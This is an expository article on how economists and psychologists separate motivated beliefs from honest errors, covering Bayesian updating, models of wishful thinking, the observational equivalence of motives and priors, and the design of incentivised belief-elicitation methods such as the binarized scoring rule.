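# Experimental methods for separating motivated beliefs from honest mistakes

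## What motivated beliefs and honest mistakes are

A motivated belief is a belief that has shifted towards what a person wants to be true, beyond what their evidence supports. An honest mistake is a wrong belief that arises because the person lacked evidence or reasoned badly or imprecisely, regardless of what they wanted. Psychologists have long argued over how to tell the two apart, and economists have more recently joined them, using experiments that vary what people want to be true while keeping the evidence the same. The distinction matters in practice because better evidence or training can correct an honest mistake, but a person with a reason to keep a belief may resist both. The same difficulty arises when developers use human judgments to train AI systems, since a rater can prefer a wrong answer for either reason.

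Suppose a student, Lena, takes a reasoning test with a large group and afterwards thinks it 60% likely that she finished in the top half. She then receives a message saying she finished in the bottom half, and she knows such messages are right three times out of four. She lowers her estimate to 46%, which is still too high. Her estimate fits two explanations. She may have found reasons to give the message little weight because she would like to be clever. Or she might have underused any message of this kind, welcome or not, because few people know how far a message that is right three times out of four should move them.

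Kunda recounted in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that early social psychologists assumed people believe what they want to believe. Critics in the 1970s replied that they could explain every supposed demonstration of this without any motive. For instance, a student who has always done well has fair grounds for blaming one bad result on luck. Some theorists concluded that experiments on how people explain their successes and failures could never settle whether motives were involved.

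Kunda responded by asking how a wish could shape a belief. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, and a person with a directional goal wants a particular one. Someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically may recall more past successes than failures, and may build a theory of why their personality suits study, without noticing that their search was one-sided. But they still need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and when they can't build one, they accept the conclusion they didn't want. This account explains how a wish could shape a belief, but it doesn't show that a wish shaped any particular belief. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, still describes the debate as unsettled, while finding the evidence for motives compelling.

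### Belief as a probability

To call Lena's 46% too high, we need a standard to compare it with. The usual standard treats a belief as a probability. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A signal is a piece of evidence whose reliability the person knows, such as Lena's message. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, determines what the posterior should be, given the prior and the signal's reliability.

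The rule is simplest in log odds: the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. Log odds are zero at 50%, positive above and negative below, and on this scale evidence adds up:

log odds after = log odds before + log [ P(signal if the claim is true) / P(signal if the claim is false) ]

Lena's claim is that she finished in the top half. Her prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. A "bottom half" message has a 25% chance of appearing if she is in the top half and a 75% chance if she is not, a ratio of one third, whose logarithm is −1.10. Adding the two logarithms gives −0.69, which means odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. This is the Bayesian benchmark, the posterior implied by the prior and the signal under probability theory. A "top half" message would have added 1.10 and raised her probability to 82%. The two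 messages change her probability by different amounts, 27 and 22 percentage points, but they are equally strong evidence and change her log odds by the same amount. Researchers who compare reactions to good and bad news therefore often prefer log odds to percentages.

The benchmark depends on a person's prior belief. Someone who started at 80% should end at 57% after the same bad news, without any error or motive. An observer who doesn't know a person's prior may therefore be unable to tell a motivated belief from one that started from a different prior.

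### How people go wrong without wanting to

Missing evidence is the simplest cause of honest mistakes. Suppose Lena never receives a message and knows only that the questions felt easy. Her 60% estimate may be reasonable given what she knows, but if the questions felt easy to everyone, she may still have finished near the bottom.

Noise is random error in how a person reads, remembers or reports a probability. If Lena is asked for the same probability three times, she might say 25%, 40% and 33%. These errors tend to cancel out over many answers, except near the ends of the scale. Someone whose benchmark is 2% can err much further upwards than downwards, so the average answer in a group of such people can be too high even if none of them hopes for a particular outcome.

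Under conservatism, a person changes their belief less than the benchmark requires, whether the news is good or bad. If Lena gives every signal half its proper weight, the bad message subtracts 0.55 from her log odds instead of 1.10 and leaves her at the 46% she reported. A good message would have raised her belief only to 72%.

Neglecting base rates can produce much larger errors. A base rate is how common something is before you look at the particular case. Suppose the message tells Lena, again with 75% reliability, that she is in the top tenth of the group. Her odds of being there were 1 to 9 and should become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If she forgets how rare a top-tenth result is, she will say 75%, which is flattering and three times too high even though vanity played no part in the error.

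People also double count related evidence. Suppose two friends tell Lena that she did well, and both heard it from the same assistant. If the assistant is as reliable as the messages, the news should raise her belief from 60% to 82%. If she treats the friends as independent sources, she adds the 1.10 twice and arrives at 93%.

Bénabou (2021), in *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, a lecture on the economics of wishful thinking, counts base-rate neglect and confirmation bias among the fixed, "wired-in" biases. Confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks, is easy to confuse with motivated belief. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, separate the two using the example of a person who starts out insecure about an ability. Confirmation bias would lead that person to take ambiguous feedback as further proof of weakness, while a wish to think well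 of oneself would lead them to read it favorably. According to the studies Bénabou and Tirole cite, most people read it favorably.

The comparison suggests a general test, which is to change what the person wants while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the belief changes. Suppose Lena learns before the message arrives that everyone in the bottom half will get free tutoring, which she badly wants. She will still say 46% if she is merely conservative, but her estimate should fall if her wishes were keeping it high.

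In practice the two causes can mix. Bénabou points out that motivated beliefs can work through ordinary cognitive limits, which makes them harder to detect. For example, Lena might be slow to revise her opinion only when the news is bad. This is a case of what researchers call asymmetric updating, which means giving good news more or less weight than equally reliable bad news.

### Why a belief could be worth having

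In standard economic theory, people have no reason to deceive themselves. Information can help them choose, and they can ignore it if it doesn't, so its value is never negative. A motive here means a reason other than accuracy for preferring one belief to another. Bénabou and Tirole divide motives into affective ones, where the belief feels good, and functional ones, where it helps the person get something done.

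Comfort about the future is an affective motive. A person who expects good health enjoys that expectation now, years before knowing the outcome. Pride is another, since people enjoy believing that they are talented or good-looking. People also want a clear conscience. In the experiments on "moral wiggle room" that Bénabou and Tirole review, participants used flimsy excuses for dishonesty, or tried to ignore or delegate the harm they did to others.

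Wanting to persuade others is a functional motive for holding a belief. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel have proposed that humans evolved the capacity for self-deception because people who believe their own claims convince others more easily. This evolutionary explanation remains a hypothesis, but a sincere speaker has less to conceal whether or not it is true.

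Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), focus mainly on another functional motive, the will to keep going. Suppose Lena counts the effort of finishing a course as a loss of 30 and passing as a gain of 100. Planning in advance, she thinks the effort worthwhile if her chance of passing exceeds 30%. When the evening for study comes, she values the later reward at only 60, so she works only if she thinks her chance exceeds 50%. If her true chance is 40%, she quits against her own plan when she judges it accurately, but keeps studying when she inflates it to 55%. A habit of inflating her chances could also keep her in courses where her chance is 20% and she would do better to quit.

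This motive can also lower people's opinions of themselves. When talent can replace effort, thinking highly of oneself tempts one to work less. A successful athlete may then prefer to think that past competitions were easy, so as to train hard for the next one.

### Balancing the pleasure against the cost

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) presents a formal model in which people take comfort in optimism about the future. At each moment, a person enjoys both their circumstances and their expectations, and their wellbeing is the average of this enjoyment over time. Optimism makes expectations more enjoyable, but the person also acts on the optimistic belief and so makes worse choices. The model rules out enjoying the thought of being rich tomorrow while saving as though one will be poor. It assigns each person the beliefs that make their average enjoyment as high as possible,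 and the person does not consciously choose them. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest, as one interpretation, that people start with a rosy estimate and think harder about it the more they stand to lose.

A little optimism is worthwhile because it brings pleasure, while a plan slightly different from the best one gives almost the same result. In a simplified version of the model, let *p* be the probability that Lena's evidence supports and *q* the one she believes. The distortion gives her a pleasure of *b*(*q* − *p*), where *b* measures how much she enjoys believing the claim. Acting on it causes a loss of ½*c*(*q* − *p*)², where *c* measures how harmful errors are. (The square arises if, for example, she picks a course level to match her belief and her loss grows with the square of the mismatch.) With *b* = 13 and *c* = 100, a shift of one percentage point brings a pleasure of 0.13 and a loss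 of 0.005. At 26 points, the pleasure and the loss both equal 3.38. The best distortion is halfway, at *b*/*c*, or 13 points. Lena's evidence supports 33%, so she believes 46%.

The distortion *b*/*c* grows with the benefit of the belief. If *b* doubles, Lena believes 59%. An experimenter can raise the benefit with an outcome stake, which is something a person gains or loses depending on which claim is true, whatever they report. Outside the laboratory, Bénabou and Tirole expect the strongest denial in people who hold a lot of something they cannot easily sell, such as housing or a specialised skill, because bad news about its value hurts them most. Bénabou adds that distortion is more likely when the consequences of being wrong are far off.

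It also shrinks as errors have worse consequences for the person who makes them. If *c* doubles, Lena drops to 40%. An accuracy bonus, which pays her for a correct report whichever claim is true, should have this effect. Political opinions are the standard example of errors with little consequence, since a single vote hardly ever decides an election, though Bénabou and Tirole caution that people's convictions also affect their standing with others and their view of themselves. Honest mistakes can shrink too when accuracy matters more. In studies that Kunda reviewed, participants who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, although they had no reason to favour any particular answer. Other errors persisted under the same conditions, seemingly because people knew no better method. An error that disappears when accuracy is rewarded may therefore have been due to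 haste.

Finally, distortion needs ambiguous evidence. The formula *b*/*c* leaves this out, and Brunnermeier and Parker impose only the weak limit that nobody can believe in an impossible event. Someone can expect to win the lottery, for example, only if she has a ticket. *Wishful Thinking* adds what its model treats as a cost of fooling oneself. If that cost also rises with the square of the distortion, at a rate *k*, Lena's best distortion becomes *b*/(*c* + *k*). *k* is small for a vague message, but for a published ranking with her name near the bottom it is so large that she has to accept the result. This formalizes Kunda's condition that people need a plausible justification. How much ambiguity they need is an empirical question, and Bénabou and Tirole think very little is often enough.

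In Rigoli's model, the wish affects belief at a later stage. The mind first unconsciously computes the correct Bayesian posterior. It then accepts whichever hypothesis has the higher expected value, given what the person would gain or lose by accepting it if it is true and if it is false. In one of Rigoli's examples, a person accepts a claim that their own unconscious inference gave a 20% probability.

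### Distortion that ignores its cost

Other economists doubt that beliefs result from a trade-off. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, objects that if they did, bias would be extreme where errors had no consequences and would vanish where the consequences were serious. The formula *b*/*c* does behave this way, although adding a penalty for self-deception would limit the bias when *c* is small.

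In Mayraz's alternative model, a wish acts like one more piece of evidence. The person takes the log odds they would hold if they did not care about the answer, and adds a constant multiplied by the difference between what they gain if the claim is true and what they gain if it is false. The constant is positive for optimists, negative for pessimists and zero for realists. If Lena's wish adds 0.55, her log odds rise from −0.69 to −0.14, which again gives a belief of 46%. *Twisting the truth* (Kovach, 2020) presents a related model in which people overestimate the probability of states of the world where something they already hold pays well.

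Mayraz's model shares two of the trade-off model's three predictions. The first is that higher stakes strengthen the wish's effect on belief. If Lena stands to gain twice as much from a top-half finish, her wish adds 1.10 to her log odds, which cancels the bad news completely and leaves her at 60%. The second is that ambiguity matters, because certainty corresponds to infinite log odds, which no finite wish can shift. The models differ on what happens when errors become more harmful. If errors are twice as harmful, Lena falls from 46% to 40% in the trade-off model but stays at 46% in Mayraz's. Mayraz applies this to crime. A longer sentence makes getting caught worse, but it also strengthens the offender's wish not to be caught, and therefore the belief that they won't be, so harsher punishment may deter very little.

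Experiments that randomly assign which outcome a person benefits from can test the disagreement directly, by raising the accuracy bonus while keeping the outcome stake fixed. They also have to hold the available information fixed because, as Mayraz acknowledges, people with more at stake may find better evidence. That would reduce their bias even if wishful thinking itself did not depend on the cost of being wrong.

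## Why a wrong or lopsided belief does not by itself show a motive

If a wish acts on belief like one more piece of evidence, as in Mayraz's model, it is hard to detect from beliefs alone. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2021) proved a formal version of this for a simple and natural model of motives. He showed that every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no motive who started from a different prior and will hold exactly the same beliefs whatever signal arrives.

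### A wish that looks like a prior

Suppose Lena's evidence supports a 50% chance that she finished in the top half, or odds of 1 to 1. Her wish to be clever doubles the odds to 2 to 1, so she says 67%. She then receives a message that is right three times out of four. If it is favourable, her evidence now supports odds of 3 to 1, her wish doubles them to 6 to 1, and she says 86%. If it is unfavourable, her evidence supports odds of 1 to 3, her wish doubles them to 2 to 3, and she says 40%.

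Omar took the same test and doesn't care how he did, but good results on earlier tests give him good reason to start at 67%. His odds of 2 to 1 become 6 to 1 after a favourable message and 2 to 3 after an unfavourable one, so he reports 86% or 40%, as Lena does. Further messages won't help a researcher tell them apart, because Lena's doubling and Omar's higher starting odds both make the final odds twice as high. Lena's 40% is too high because her evidence supports only 25%, but a researcher can't tell that without knowing what evidence she started with.

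Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, restates the model behind this result, in which a person trades accuracy against the appeal of a belief. For a claim that is either true or false, let *p* be the probability that the evidence supports, *q* the one the person believes, and *v* how much more they like believing that the claim is true than that it is false. They hold the *q* that maximises

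*v* × *q* − [ *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as they move apart. The maximum gives the same rule as Mayraz's model, with *v* as the amount the wish adds:

log odds of *q* = log odds of *p* + *v*

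Lena's *v* is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69, and it could just as well have been part of her prior.

Little concludes that comparing how people with different priors or party loyalties respond to information cannot reveal a motive. The result also implies that a pattern of beliefs a Bayesian could have formed is no evidence that the people who hold those beliefs lacked a motive.

### What the equivalence assumes

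The result assumes that Lena's wish shifts her belief only once. If the wish instead doubles her odds again each time she reads a message, her starting odds of 2 to 1 become 12 to 1 after a favourable message and 4 to 3 after an unfavourable one.

| | Before the message | After a favourable message | After an unfavourable message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's evidence alone | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Lena, if her wish tilts her belief once | 67% | 86% | 40% |
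| Omar, who has no motive | 67% | 86% | 40% |
| Lena, if her wish acts again on each message | 67% | 92% | 57% |

The gap widens as messages accumulate. After two favourable and two unfavourable messages, which cancel out, Omar is back at 67%, while Lena reaches 97% if her wish affects her update every time.

Even then, a researcher has to know how informative she thought the messages were. Someone without a motive would also move from 67% to 92% after a favourable message, or to 57% after an unfavourable one, if they thought that favourable messages went to 37.5% of people in the top half and 6.25% of people in the bottom half. A favourable message would then be strong evidence of being in the top half, while an unfavourable one would be only weak evidence of being in the bottom half, because most people in both halves would get one. Little and Nunnari (2025) make the general point in *Does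 Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that a prior and a posterior don't reveal whether someone followed Bayes' rule unless one also knows how they should have interpreted the information. Many experimenters therefore use artificial signals and tell participants how reliable the signals are, although real information, such as political news, doesn't come with a stated error rate.

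The equivalence also assumes that the motive concerns how the world is. Bronnikov's example is a citizen who would rather believe in peace than in war, which is easier to imagine than one who likes assigning war a probability of exactly 87%. If people had preferences about the probabilities themselves, some would respond to evidence in ways that no Bayesian would. The motive also has to stay the same throughout. If a person acquires it partway through the evidence, a fixed change to the prior may no longer reproduce their beliefs, and several experiments make use of this.

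### Most people can reasonably think they are above average

A lopsided pattern across a group can be as ambiguous as one person's belief. Most people rate themselves better than average, and psychologists long took this as a sign of overconfidence, since only half can be in the top half. Benoît and Dubra (2011) objected in *Apparent Overconfidence* that a population of rational Bayesians could give the same answers.

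Suppose Lena's group first tries an easy practice question, which everyone in the top half and 60% of the bottom half answer correctly. Each person knows these rates and whether they got the question right, but nothing else. In a group of 100, 80 people answer correctly, and 50 of those are in the top half. Each of the 80 should therefore put their chance of being in the top half at 62.5%, so four people in five correctly think they are probably above average.

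A hard question can instead lead most people to conclude that they are probably in the bottom half. If, in a group of 100, 40% of the top half and nobody in the bottom half can answer it, 80 people fail. Of those 80, 30 are in the top half, so each person who fails should put their chance of being there at 37.5%. Benoît and Dubra point out that people commonly rate themselves above average on simple tasks and below average on difficult ones. A general wish to feel superior would not predict the low ratings on difficult tasks.

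Probabilities are more informative than rankings here. After the easy question, 80 people should say 62.5% and 20 should say zero. The average is 50%, as it must be in any group whose beliefs fit the facts. If the 80 said 75% instead, the average would be 60%, and the group would be overconfident.

In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) ran an experiment designed to address this objection and could not reject the hypothesis that their participants were rational and unbiased. But in two later experiments with easy quizzes, Benoît and colleagues found that people placed themselves too high, in a way that rational people who cared only about money would not. That is better evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't identify a motive. The participants may have enjoyed thinking well of themselves, or they may have failed to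 realise how easy the quiz was for everyone else.

### Different trust in sources

People can also disagree about the same news because they trust its source to different degrees. Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change and concluded that the findings fit equally well with people wanting accurate beliefs but differing in which information they find credible. They claimed that the existing studies couldn't identify motives, not that motives are rare.

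It can be rational to start distrusting a source only after it contradicts one's beliefs, so doing so does not by itself show a motive. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a policy works, and thinks an unfamiliar newspaper is equally likely to be always right or to print claims at random, half of them false. The newspaper reports that the policy failed. Given the reader's beliefs, there was a 10% chance that a newspaper that is always right would print this, and a 50% chance that a random one would. The reader should therefore lower the probability that the newspaper is reliable from 50% to 17%. A second reader, who began with only 10% confidence in the policy, should raise it to 64%. The two readers now disagree about the newspaper's reliability, although neither has a motive.

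People may disagree because they trust different sources, but what they want to believe may also affect which sources they trust. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models how a motive to hold one belief can distort others connected with it. For instance, someone who wants to think well of a politician may come to distrust the newspapers that criticise him. A researcher who finds that differences in trust explain a disagreement therefore still has to ask where those differences came from.

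### The dispute over optimism about life events

To study optimism, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues asked participants to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as a serious illness. Participants then saw how common each misfortune was among people like them, and estimated their own chances again. They revised their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. Sharot and colleagues took this as a sign that people absorb good news more readily than bad news.

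Shah and colleagues replied that the procedure could create such a pattern without any optimism. One problem is deciding what counts as bad news. Suppose a man believes that 30% of people get a certain illness, but puts his own risk at 10% because he exercises and has no family history of it. He then learns that the true average is 20%. Because this is higher than his own 10%, the researcher classes it as bad news and expects him to raise his estimate. But the average is lower than he had believed, so if he gives his personal evidence the same weight as before, he should lower his estimate to 6%. If he does, the researcher will wrongly conclude that he ignored bad news.

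Another problem is that equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in log odds. Suppose a woman also believes the average is 30%, but her personal evidence triples her odds and puts her own risk at 56%. If she learns that the average is 20%, she should lower her estimate to 43%. If she learns that it is 40%, she should raise it only to 67%. Good news therefore moves her estimate further than bad news, as it would in wishful thinking, even though she has updated correctly. If her personal evidence pointed to low risk, bad news could move her estimate further instead.

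*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, a 2017 study, addressed the objection by comparing participants' revisions with those a simulated Bayesian would make from the same starting points. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, whereas the simulated Bayesian did not. The difference remained after statistically adjusting for participants' initial estimates of their own risk and of the average risk. This is stronger evidence for optimism than the original comparison, though some simulations by Shah and colleagues had given different results. The conclusion therefore still depends on assumptions about how a rational person would combine an average with what they know about themselves.

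### Can anyone test for political motives?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argued that a suitable experiment can separate political motives from an honest search for the truth. In his account, someone seeking the truth weighs new evidence by its reliability. Existing beliefs affect that weight under confirmation bias, and group loyalty affects it under politically motivated reasoning.

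Some popular tests therefore cannot show a motive. Kahan, writing for his Cultural Cognition Project, rejects studies that show only that people didn't change their minds. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim should still be 97% sure after seeing evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false. A better test keeps the evidence the same and changes which side it favours. Researchers might describe one study of gun permits to everyone, but tell half of the participants that crime fell and the other half that it rose. Participants who rate the study's methods higher when the result suits their party are basing their rating on something other than the methods.

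Party members, however, also differ in their priors, and a surprising result is a fair reason to doubt a study, just as it was for the newspaper. Kahan proposes using new issues, on which people have no prior belief to defend, so that a gap between the parties would point to loyalty. But honest inferences from a party's position could also produce that gap. Little and Nunnari note that someone who sincerely thinks their party tends to support better policies has good reason to follow its endorsement on a proposal they have never heard of.

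Kahan has also argued that people who are good at reasoning use their skill to defend their side, and so show the most political bias. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticised the experiments behind this idea for concentrating on people's political identities and neglecting their more specific prior beliefs. They added that the experiments lacked an unbiased benchmark, and measured how people judged new information but not what they believed afterwards. In their own two studies, Tappin and colleagues gave Americans imperfect but informative signals about disputed political facts, measured their beliefs before and after, and compared the results with a Bayesian benchmark. They found little evidence that more analytic thinkers deviated further from this benchmark in their party's favour.

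This counts against the claim about skilled reasoners, but it leaves open whether people have political motives at all. If a motive had already tilted someone's belief, as in Little's model, both the prior and the posterior would be tilted, and comparing them would show no bias. *Reasoning about climate change*, a 2023 article, insists on controlling for prior beliefs, because a link between identity and judgment that disappears under that control is not positive evidence of a motive. The article also acknowledges that political identity may have shaped those priors.

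Comparing people with different levels of numeracy may still help to distinguish calculation errors from a lean towards one side. *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, a 2024 study, scored the two separately. More numerate participants made smaller errors overall, but there was moderate evidence that numeracy had no effect on how far people leaned towards their existing attitude. Poor arithmetic therefore probably did not cause the lean, though differences in priors or trust could have.

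### Routes to identification

Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a test has to manipulate the motive itself, and he argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly in politics. The most direct way is to assign the motive at random. If a coin toss decides who wins money when a claim is true and who wins when it is false, the two groups should have similar priors and trust in sources. A difference in their average beliefs then comes from the assignment, provided they report what they believe and see the same evidence.

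Researchers can also vary when people learn what they have at stake. The order of information makes no difference to a Bayesian, so people who end up with the same facts and the same stake should end up with the same belief. Little and Nunnari did this in an experiment on ballot proposals, where some participants read the evidence after learning which side they would argue and others read it before. But people remember the first and last items in a series best, so an effect of order needs further checks before it can count as evidence of a motive.

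A neutral control task keeps the priors and signals the same but removes the reason to want a particular answer. Lena might judge whether a stranger finished in the top half, starting from the same probability and receiving the same kind of message as when she judged herself. If she underreacts as much to news about the stranger as to news about herself, conservatism is enough to explain her underreaction. If she underreacts only to bad news about herself, a motive becomes more likely.

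Researchers can also send messages that carry no information about whether to trust them. Thaler tells participants that the truth lies above or below a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A Bayesian should trust both messages equally, so a participant who trusts the welcome one more is responding to something other than the information in it. If wishful thinking had already biased the participant's belief, the figure would reflect that bias, so this design detects wishful thinking only when it affects how participants judge the new message.

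The remaining way to detect a motive is to observe what people do with evidence. Someone who is simply bad at probability has no obvious reason to pay to avoid a test result, or to forget poor marks sooner than good ones. Such behavior can reveal a motive even in people who correctly interpret the evidence they see, because one-sided evidence can mislead a careful reasoner who doesn't allow for how it was selected.

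## Paying people to report what they believe

Most of these designs compare beliefs, but researchers see only what people report. If Lena says there is a 60% chance that she finished in the top half, she may believe it, or she may have typed the first number that came to mind because her answer had no consequences, or she may have wanted to look capable. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) describe an experiment in which participants rated themselves higher when they had to announce their answers aloud as well as enter them on a computer. The audience could have changed what they said without changing what they believed. Economists therefore often pay a bonus for accuracy, so that a false report costs the participant money.

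### The binarized scoring rule

An experimenter can easily reward the wrong report by accident. Suppose Lena believes there is a 70% chance that she finished in the top half. She is offered $1, minus one cent for every percentage point between her report and the truth. The truth counts as 100% if she finished in the top half and 0% if she didn't. On average, she earns 58 cents by honestly reporting 70% and 70 cents by reporting 100%, so she should exaggerate if she wants to earn more.

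A scoring rule is a payment formula that makes it best for people to report the probability they actually believe. The quadratic scoring rule subtracts the square of the error from the payment, but it works only for people who care about their average payment and don't mind risk. As Holt (2026) stresses in *Belief elicitation and learning*, a cautious person can avoid risk by reporting 50%, which pays the same amount whatever happens.

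In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) solved this problem by paying people with a chance of winning a fixed prize. Lena reports a probability *q* that she finished in the top half. The experimenter checks the result and calculates her squared error, which is (1 − *q*)² if she did and *q*² if she didn't. A computer then draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and Lena wins if the number is larger than her squared error. Her chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the squared error.

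| Lena's report | Chance of winning if she is in the top half | Chance of winning if she is in the bottom half | Overall chance, given her belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

If *p* is her true belief, the last column follows the formula

chance of winning = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

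Lena can change only the final term, which is smallest when she reports exactly what she believes. Her attitude to risk no longer matters, because she either wins the prize or doesn't, and anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, participants who had to report a known probability came closer to it under this rule than under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the result in an experiment where each participant used only one of the rules.

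The formula also penalizes small misreports only lightly. Misreporting by 10 percentage points lowers Lena's chance of winning by one point, and misreporting by 20 lowers it by four. With an $8 prize, these misreports cost her 8 cents and 32 cents on average. If looking ten points more confident is worth more than 8 cents to her, she will exaggerate despite the payment.

### Choosing between a bet and a lottery

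In the matching-probability method, Lena in effect reports which lottery she would find as attractive as a bet on her own result. She states a probability, and a computer draws a number between 0% and 100%. If the number is no higher than her report, she gets the bet, which pays the prize if she finished in the top half. If it is higher, she enters a lottery with that number as her chance of winning the prize.

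If Lena's true belief is 70%, she has no reason to report anything else. If she reports 90% and the computer draws 80%, she gets the bet on herself, which she thinks has a 70% chance of winning, instead of a lottery with an 80% chance. If she reports 50% and the computer draws 60%, she gets the 60% lottery and misses the better bet on herself. Her overall chance of winning is 74.5% if she reports 70% and 72.5% if she reports 50% or 90%. A 20-point error therefore lowers her chance of winning by two percentage points, half as much as under the binarized rule with the same prize.

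### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

A payment rule also works only if people respond to it as the theory assumes. To test this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked participants to report a probability they had just been given. Participants learned, for example, that a red urn had an 8 in 10 chance of being selected, then reported how likely that was. The researchers told everyone that an honest report would give them the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw how each possible report would affect their chance of winning under the binarized rule.

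The extra information made false reports more common. Participants who saw it gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and most of the difference came from reports too close to 50%. Some participants explained that reporting 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards 50%, but participants who had it still gave false reports 32.5% of the time.

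Another group learned about the payments only through feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. They had evidently understood the question at the start, so the incentives probably caused the increase.

Showing participants the payment details can hide a real difference in beliefs. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of gender and competition, in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. When participants didn't see the payment details, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When participants saw the details, the gap was 4 points and was not statistically significant.

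A pull towards 50% can also look like conservatism. Suppose Lena starts at 60% and updates correctly, to 82% after good news or 33% after bad, but always moves her report three tenths of the way towards 50%. She reports 57% at first, then 72% or 38%. Her log odds appear to change by 0.68 after good news and 0.76 after bad, but her actual log odds changed by 1.10 either way. A researcher would conclude that she underuses evidence, and might also think she gives bad news extra weight.

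The matching-probability method has a similar weakness. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining the method's incentives increased false reports, and she attributed the increase to misunderstanding. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed the experimental tests and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reporting.

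Unpaid reports may be as accurate as paid ones when the question is neutral. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared two payment methods, the binarized rule and the matching-probability method, with unpaid reports. Both payment methods took participants more time and effort without clearly improving accuracy, and the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid reports. People who were better at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors under the matching-probability method, but not under the binarized rule.

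Participants in these experiments had no reason to misstate the probabilities they were asked about, so the results show that payment can confuse people but can't show whether it restrains those who want to flatter themselves or support a party. For questions where people may have such motives, a sensible compromise is to pay for accuracy, tell participants that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, and provide the details on request. When Danz and colleagues did this with 60 participants, only one asked for the details. The researchers were still uneasy about relying on incentives that participants cannot see. In another group, they added a short verbal description of how the prize was drawn, without any numbers, and the rate of false reports was still only 24.5%.

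Even a well-designed payment may not remove every effect of how a researcher asks the question. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that reports depended on an uninformative default created by the experiment's design, even when the incentives encouraged honesty.

### Hedging against one's own stake

Paying for accuracy causes another problem when a participant already stands to gain from one outcome. Suppose Lena will receive $100 if she finished in the top half, and can win another $100 through the binarized scoring rule. If the second $100 is worth only half as much to her as the first, she values the scoring prize more when she finished in the bottom half and gets nothing else. With a true belief of 70%, her best report is then 54%, because the lower report insures her against missing out on the first $100.

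Hedging can therefore hide wishful thinking. If the evidence supports 54% and Lena's wish has raised her belief to 70%, her hedged report of 54% will look unbiased. Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule fails when a person has a stake in the event, and cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem unless the researcher fully knows how the person values money. They thought the problem would seldom matter in the laboratory, where participants rarely care about a randomly generated event, but experiments on motivated belief often deliberately give participants a stake.

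When the stake is part of the experiment, researchers can toss a coin to decide whether to pay Lena according to either her result or her report. If her report determines her pay, she has no stake in the result to insure. Researchers can't do this when the stake lies outside the experiment, as with a participant's house or career.

### The wish to bet on oneself

People may also exaggerate because they would rather win through their own performance than by luck. Under the matching-probability method, a higher report makes Lena's payment more likely to depend on her test result than on a lottery. She might therefore report 80% while believing 70%, and accept a slightly lower chance of winning. Psychologists call this a preference for control.

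Benoît and colleagues measured this preference with about 600 students in Amsterdam and Munich, who estimated their chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. One group used the ordinary matching-probability method. For the other group, a bet on their performance in an earlier visual memory task replaced the lottery, with payoffs adjusted to give the same odds. These students were betting on themselves either way, so exaggerating their chances on the quiz gave them no extra control.

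The average report was 64.2% in the first group and 54.5% in the second. Accurate beliefs would average 50%, so a researcher using the standard method would have found 14.2 percentage points of overconfidence. According to this working paper, at least 68% of that was deliberate exaggeration. The estimate assumes that the students understood both procedures, although the second was arguably more complicated. Some exaggeration may also have remained in the second group if betting on a finished memory task felt less like betting on oneself than betting on the quiz did.

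The binarized rule has the same problem. Anyone who reports less than 50% has a better chance of winning if they did badly. In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues found that people disliked betting on their own poor performance, which gives them a reason to raise low reports as well.

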